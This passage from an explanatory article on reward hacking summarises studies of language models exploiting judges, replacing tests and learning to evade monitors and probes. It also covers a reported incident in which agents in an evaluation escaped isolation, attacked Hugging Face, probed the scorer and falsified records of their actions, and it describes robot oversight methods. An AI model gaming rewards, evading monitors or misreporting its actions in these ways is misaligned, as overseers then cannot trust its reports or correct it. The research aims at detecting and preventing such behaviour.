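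In further experiments with five of the models, harder games generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, though two of them hacked slightly less when told this. In a series of *Wordle* games where the models could remember earlier games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

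This method finds every use of a planted shortcut, but it misses any hack that the designers didn't plant. It may also count innocent behaviour as hacking, since opening the hidden solution is enough, even if the model was only looking around. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, so the experiments don't show whether penalties during training would have helped.

### Giving a judge a known bias

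Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, watched hacking develop during training. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on scores from a larger model, which judged its answers against a rubric. They then added a deliberate fault:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature could be particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. Engineers normally don't know their judge's biases, but the researchers had chosen this one, so they could compare the reward with the rubric score alone.

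Each of the four features was tested on two tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare for it to discover.

The time taken to discover the others varied greatly. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

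| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

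Within each task, hacking began later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that when good answers often contain the feature, training for quality also strengthens the feature. The pattern in timing comes from only six runs, but it implies that models may first exploit the biases that are hardest to notice, because those biases reward something good answers often contain.

Hacking also kept the model from improving as it should have. Training without the bonus for self-praise raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus left it at 36.1.

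The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could find the hacking from training logs, without seeing the separate rubric score. The agent compared early answers with late ones, formed theories about what had changed and searched for the point where the change began. The best version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, and adding the reward to their input didn't help them detect more.

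All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several. Wang and colleagues did not test penalties or repairs.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

If a monitor can detect hacking, the trainer can subtract reward whenever it does. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using the same 4-billion-parameter model as Wang and colleagues and repeating each experiment ten times. In their main task, the model wrote code and earned 3 points for passing tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could also pass by replacing the tests, and without a monitor it learned to do this in every run.

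The researchers tried two kinds of monitor: a larger language model that read the answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. Both monitors had been fairly accurate before training, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. The expected rewards they give for a monitor that is right 90% of the time match a penalty of 3 points:

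hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The 0.35 is the model's chance of solving a problem honestly, and the last term covers honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. Honest work has a higher expected reward here, and by the same arithmetic it does whenever a monitor with random errors is right more than 82.5% of the time.

A real monitor can start above that level and then become less accurate as the model learns which hacks it misses. If the model finds a style that gets half its hacks past the monitor, the expected reward for hacking is 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2, and honest work is no longer the better strategy. In the experiments, simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

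The logs contained traces of this learning. When a language model was the monitor, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The monitor was slightly less accurate on hacks with these features, but each feature correlated only very weakly with the monitor's accuracy (about −0.03), so they can't be the whole explanation.

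When answers flagged by the probe were penalised, the model first produced hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later its internal activity shifted so that the probe gave hacks lower scores, even though the model received only a reward and no direct information about the probe. Discarding the flagged answers instead prevented this shift, but the model could still hack in ways the probe had always missed.

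Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. With the strongest penalty that scaled with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Even without a monitor, easier problems reduced the share of runs that hacked from 100% to 60%. This fits the toy-box example, in which a trick spreads more slowly when honest attempts often succeed.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the monitors flag more answers, added easier problems, and either used a stronger language model as the judge or discarded the answers the probe flagged. In a medical chat task, the model had earned reward by agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses. The improved monitors reduced this behavior by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance.

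In the other task, the model wrote biographies and earned extra reward by inventing facts. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged later.

Penalising detected hacks can therefore work, but a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts whether the penalties will succeed. The evidence comes from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. They warn that monitoring can't replace careful task design.

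Another option is to keep the monitor out of training. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, intervened while a trained model was running. They gave it programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. Whenever the model's internal activity moved too far in a direction associated with hacking, their program reduced the activity in that direction to a set limit. They report that this significantly reduced hacking without a comparable loss of ability. Because the model never trains against this monitor, it does not learn to evade it.

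Catching reward hacks early may also prevent other problems. Wong and colleagues and Meek and colleagues both cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as evidence that models that learn reward hacking in training can later misbehave more widely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing answers.

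Unintended faults in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into getting past this check, although OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't include it.

The agents were attempting reward tampering as Everitt and Hutter describe it, but with an evaluation score instead of a training reward. Some tried to interfere with the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of the agents' own actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others.

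This is more relevant to the dispute about reward-seeking than a program that cheats on its tests, because the agents investigated the scoring process itself. It does not settle the dispute, though, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose between finishing it and getting a good score. The agents may also have treated a passing score as their task, and METR reports that a general inclination to help other agents was another reason for joining in. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

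METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The main model involved was unreleased. Redwood Research, which contributed a staff member to the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The case shows what one model did under unusual conditions, so it doesn't establish how most models behave.

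A simple precaution is to check that every task has an honest solution. If honest attempts can never succeed, any trick that sometimes works will earn more reward than they do.

### Signs to watch for during training

The clearest warning of exploitation, as with reward models and reinforcement programs, is a reward that keeps rising while an independent check stays flat or falls. For a grasping robot, an engineer could have the hand lift after every hundredth attempt and record whether the object rises too. If the judge counts more and more grasps as successful but the object stays on the table just as often, the judge is probably wrong. A flat result can also mean that the test is too easy or too coarse to detect real improvement.

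A sudden jump in reward is also worth investigating. In the toy-box example, the trick appeared in 11% of attempts after three rounds and 76% after five. In five of the six hacked runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the planted feature became much more common within 100 steps of the start of hacking. Real skills can also appear suddenly, so the engineer should compare the highest-rewarded attempts from before and after the jump to see what changed.

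But a curve can be smooth even when the model is exploiting its reward. In the sixth run, the model had to produce a difficult layout to get the bonus, and the share of its highest-scoring answers that used this layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

It is also a bad sign if the learner's success disappears when a second judge scores it. Passing this test may prove little, though, if the two judges are alike. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models on the same answers fell by 30% to 34%, although they had played no part in the training.

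A second judge can score the hacked model higher. One of Wang and colleagues' models, which had learned to praise its own answers, scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On a general benchmark judged by a language model, the hacked model scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. The researchers suspect that hacking can produce habits that this judge happens to score highly.

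A second judge is therefore most useful when it has different information from the first. For the hand that only seemed to hold an object, the second judge could be a camera at the side, a force sensor in the fingers or a person who tries to take the object away.

If engineers penalise flagged behaviour, the learner may stop hacking or may learn to avoid the monitor. Either would reduce the number of flagged attempts, so the engineers need to inspect some unflagged attempts to find out which happened.

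## Deciding which judgements people should keep

A person can check whether a robot is holding an object by trying to take it out of the robot's fingers, but nobody can do this after every attempt. The designer has to choose which judgements are worth a person's time. It helps to choose separately for each kind of outcome, such as a plate reaching the rack or a glass breaking, because each may need a different arrangement, even on the same robot.

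### Four questions about each outcome

1. Can someone undo a mistake? A toy in the wrong box takes seconds to move, but a broken glass stays broken.
2. Can a sensor or program measure the outcome itself, and not just something that usually goes with it?
3. Would a person notice the outcome, and soon enough to act? OpenAI's raters couldn't see that the robot's hand was only in front of the object.
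4. How often does it happen? A person can rate ten table settings a day, but not ten decisions a second.

| Can someone undo a mistake? | Can a program measure the outcome? | Would a person notice? | How often? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Any | Automatic signal, with audits |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | Manual reward |
| Yes | No | Yes | Often | Trained judge, with a person who can cancel its rewards |
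| Yes | No | No | Any | No reward until there is a better sensor or view |
| No | Yes or no | Yes, in time | Any | Automatic reward, with a person who can block actions |
| No | Yes | Not in time | Any | Automatic reward, with a fixed limit that blocks actions |
| No | No | Not in time | Any | Keep the robot away from the situation |

The table contains two kinds of human veto. A person can cancel a reward that an automatic judge gave by mistake, or block an action before the robot carries it out. Cancelling the reward keeps the robot from learning the wrong behaviour, but only blocking the action stops the robot from breaking the glass.

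A designer can also change the answers by changing the setup. Practising with plastic cups makes most mistakes reversible, a second camera can make a bad grip visible, and slowing the arm gives a person more time to react.

### Why a penalty comes too late

Suppose a robot has five actions it has never tried, all valued at zero, and one of them pushes a glass off the table. If it chooses at random, it has a one in five chance of breaking the glass on its first step. A larger penalty would not change this, because the penalty arrives after the glass has fallen.

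Model-free learners do not predict the consequences of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such a learner avoids a harmful act only after it has tried that act or a similar one, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error*.

They discuss three partial solutions. A robot could make its mistakes in simulation, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks. It could start by imitating a careful person, but small differences from her behaviour might be dangerous, and later training by reward could bring harmful actions back. A learner with a good model of the world might foresee harm that it has never caused, much as chemists know to avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

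### Training a model to block actions

Saunders and colleagues had a person block a learner's dangerous actions until a trained model could take over. At each step, the learner proposed an action, and the person either allowed it or replaced it with a safe one and gave the learner a penalty. The researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these decisions. Once the Blocker did well on examples held out of its training, it replaced the person.

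The researchers tested this on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. Two of the researchers did the blocking for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the games slowed down.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
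| *Road Runner* | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners that received penalties but no blocking caused far fewer, though they never stopped completely. In *Pong*, the catastrophes continued because the learner forgot what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped attempting these actions only when the researchers turned learning off and made it always take its top-rated action. A Blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the robot keeps learning.

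*Road Runner* was harder because the learner could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. With an early version of the Blocker, the learner learned after 16 million frames to wait in the top right corner for its enemy to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The correction was worth the time, but one death in 10,000 frames would still be far too many for a robot near people.

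Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the learner had already known how to avoid the catastrophe, it might have attempted it only once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days of watching without a break. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge, the researchers estimate at least a year. Training the Blocker takes longer when the learner rarely attempts catastrophes, because the person has to wait longer for each example. The researchers suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, which is sensible in a simulation but not in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

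All the catastrophes in these experiments could be avoided at the last moment. Stepping in that late works for a cup near the edge of a table, but not for a pan that the robot left on the stove an hour ago. The person also has to be quick. Knox and colleagues assumed in their work with Nexi that people take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. With that delay, an arm moving at half a metre per second would travel another 10 to 40 cm before the person pressed the button.

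A newer method is meant to detect trouble before a person reacts. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trains a classifier on the five moments before each human correction, while the robot is still in control. Because the classifier learns to predict when a person is about to step in, it will also miss dangers that people tend to miss.

### Combining a success detector with human corrections

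Blocking an action doesn't show the robot how to do the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system for real robots in which a success detector gives the reward and a person corrects the movements:

1. The operator steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a detector that is usually more than 95% accurate.
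2. She records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises, and the detector rewards it only for completing the task. The operator takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or into trouble, and does so less often as it improves.

Training took 1 to 2.5 hours on nearly every task, and six hours for fitting a timing belt with two arms. The robots then succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, so the failure rate on each is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Three of the tasks show how much the corrections mattered.

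| Task | Training time | Success | Success with 200 demonstrations but no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 48% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 100% | 0% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the robot a much larger space to explore. HIL-SERL failed all 15 trials of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, while their system, SiLRI, succeeded in all 15 after 65 minutes of training. When they moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success rate fell to 53%.

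SiLRI also lets the operator overrule rewards by correcting the success detector with a foot pedal, and the detector then retrains on those corrections. Zhao and colleagues consider this necessary because a detector that was 95% precise beforehand can still make many mistakes once the robot starts learning.

They found that stepping in at every small error made the robot too dependent on help, so they wrote rules for the operator. She completes the first three to five attempts herself. After that, when the robot makes a serious error, she lets it continue until time runs out, and steps in early only if it has made the same error twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, she demonstrates the whole task again. These rules suit only mistakes that someone can undo.

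People's corrections are often flawed. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study of eight people supervising a simulated robot. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. SiLRI allows for this by imitating people closely where they act consistently and relying more on reward where they don't.

Corrections can also take up much of the operator's time. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 84% on five tasks, with the operator controlling the robot for 54% of the training steps. The paper's own system reached 90% with the operator in control for less than 1% of the steps, after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task. People took over from this system mainly for safety, early in training.

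The robot still needed a lot of help, but software provided it. One controller steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and another carried out a plan built from ready-made movements for the task. Lin and colleagues tested the robot without the second controller on two tasks, and it never succeeded at either. Much of the work had therefore moved from the operator to an engineer, which is worthwhile only if the robot will repeat the task often enough.

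### When the robot should ask for help

A person who might have to take over usually has to watch the robot. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, leave the watching to Robometer, the model that rewarded a robot arm in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Robometer estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and the robot hands over control in either of two cases:

- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 estimates and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak, as might happen after the robot drops something.
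- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 estimates, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

The expert then finishes the attempt, and the robot learns by imitation. The robot isn't trained to raise Robometer's score, so an error in the score causes a missed or unnecessary request for help instead of teaching the robot bad behaviour.

Deciding when to request help is a good use for a fallible judge. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained directly on Robometer's reward in a simulated stacking task learned to stack the wrong object. The researchers corrected the reward by returning every object not named in the instruction to its starting place in the simulated images before scoring them. In three training runs with this reward, success rose from 19% to 82% and the wrong-object stacks disappeared. The correction requires a simulator, but a request for help also works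 on a real robot.

Li and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks. Four were long simulated tasks from LIBERO, where another trained model stood in for the human expert. In the other four, a real robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, put a marker in a cup, move bread from a toaster to a bowl, and take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket. The table shows the real arm's success rate without help, before training and after two rounds of corrections. ThriftyDAgger triggers a request for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky, and Diff-DAgger does so when the robot's policy is uncertain.

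| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Marker into cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Bread into bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying the basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger tied for first on the marker task and came second on the bread task, where it had one fewer success in 20 trials than the leading method. Over all four real tasks, it succeeded in 51 of 80 trials, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger. Chance could easily explain both differences. In simulation, Reward-DAgger had the highest final success rate on two of the four tasks.

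The researchers also measured

return on human effort = success rate with help available / (1 + share of attempts in which the expert takes over)

A robot that succeeds in 90% of its attempts but asks for help in half of them scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, the same as a robot that succeeds in 60% and never asks for help. Reward-DAgger scored highest in nine of the 12 comparisons on the real arm, and Diff-DAgger scored highest in the other three. But when the robot asked for help during these measurements, a person only judged whether the attempt was still recoverable, without taking over, and recoverable attempts counted as successes.

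The formula also gives the same score, 0.5, to a robot that always calls a perfect helper and to one that works alone and fails half the time. Scoring them equally may be acceptable for sorting toys, but not for carrying glasses. Reward-DAgger would usually react too late to save a glass, because it responds only after progress has stalled or fallen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use when the risks are high.

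### What an audit can rule out

When a machine issues the rewards, a person can audit them by checking a random sample of rewarded episodes. If a fraction f of the rewards are false, the chance that n checks find none is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the false-reward rate is about 1%, a person who checks 300 randomly chosen episodes has a 5% chance of finding no false rewards. So if the person finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. At 30 seconds each, the checks take 2.5 hours. Finding one false reward would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

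A clean audit can still miss a rare exploit. If an exploit accounts for 0.1% of rewarded episodes, checking 300 episodes will miss it about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of catching it, the person would need to check about 3,000 episodes, which would take 25 hours.

The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the episodes. The trick of dropping toys behind the box, for example, spread to most attempts within five rounds of training. Small audits repeated during training would catch it better than one large audit at the start.

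| Rounds of training | Share of rewarded episodes that use the trick | Chance that 20 checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 61% |
| 2 | 11% | 9% |

The three audits together take half an hour, and the chance that they all miss the trick is about 5%. A single audit of 300 episodes at round 0 would take five times as long and miss it 22% of the time. Sampling only rewarded episodes also helps, because the trick always earns a reward and honest attempts usually don't.

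These figures assume that the person recognises every false reward she sees. If she overlooks half of them, the bound from 300 clean checks doubles to 2%, and if she sees only what the judge saw, she may overlook them all. *SOLE-R1* (2026) measures success with criteria that neither the robot's policy nor its reward model can access, such as whether a drawer has closed to within a set distance.

### A robot that clears the table

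Suppose an owner wants a household robot to move dishes from the table to a rack, a job its programmers never planned for. She could divide the work like this:

| Outcome | Reward | Veto | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish in the rack | Machine: a success detector using a camera | Owner: cancels false rewards with a pedal | Owner: checks the rack and recordings from a second camera |
| Dish about to fall | Machine: a penalty after each block | Owner: stops the arm with a button | Owner: counts dropped dishes |
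| Arm pressing too hard | Machine: a penalty from a force sensor | Machine: a fixed limit stops the arm | Owner: tests the limit each week with a spring scale |
| Dishes arranged as she likes | Owner: one press after each meal | None | None, since she is the standard |
| Robot stuck | None | Machine: stops and calls the owner | Owner: counts missed and unnecessary calls |

The force limit has to be automatic because the owner can't see how hard the arm is pressing. The robot in *PAKT* (2026) pauses while its operator holds down a button, but the researchers note that this does not guarantee a maximum force.

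The robot practises with plastic dishes, and each attempt takes 30 seconds, including returning the dish to the table. These times are illustrative, but two hours of practice is within the range Luo and colleagues report for most tasks.

| Stage | Owner's time |
|---|---|
| Recording examples for the detector and 20 demonstrations | 30 minutes |
| Supervising practice with plastic dishes | 2 hours |
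| Checking 20 rewarded episodes after each half-hour of practice | 40 minutes |
| Checking 300 rewarded episodes after practice ends | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Supervising the first 100 china dishes | 50 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours 30 minutes |

If clearing the table takes her ten minutes, she will need 39 evenings to get this time back. A manufacturer could save her some of that time by training many robots at once before delivery. In *Recova* (2026), four robot stations ran together for 14 minutes, and people controlled them for 11% of their combined running time.

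The owner also needs rules for when to stop:

1. Practice ends when the robot has succeeded in 18 of its last 20 attempts without help. If that hasn't happened after two hours, she stops anyway and asks an engineer to look for the cause.
2. If a small audit finds a false reward, practice pauses until the detector has retrained on that episode and passed a new check.
3. Learning stays off during the final audit and afterwards. If the audit finds a false reward, the detector needs repair, the robot needs more practice and the owner needs to check 300 new episodes.
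4. If the robot drops a china dish, it goes back to plastic.
5. If the force limit stops the arm, the robot stays off until someone has found out why.
6. Any change to the robot's policy, cameras or detector cancels the audit result.

Even if the robot moved 100 china dishes without breaking any, that would rule out only a breakage rate above 3%. At eight dishes a night, it could still break one every four evenings. It would have to move nearly 9,000 dishes in a row without a breakage to show that it breaks fewer than one a year. No household will run that test, so the owner should herself clear away any dish she couldn't bear to lose.
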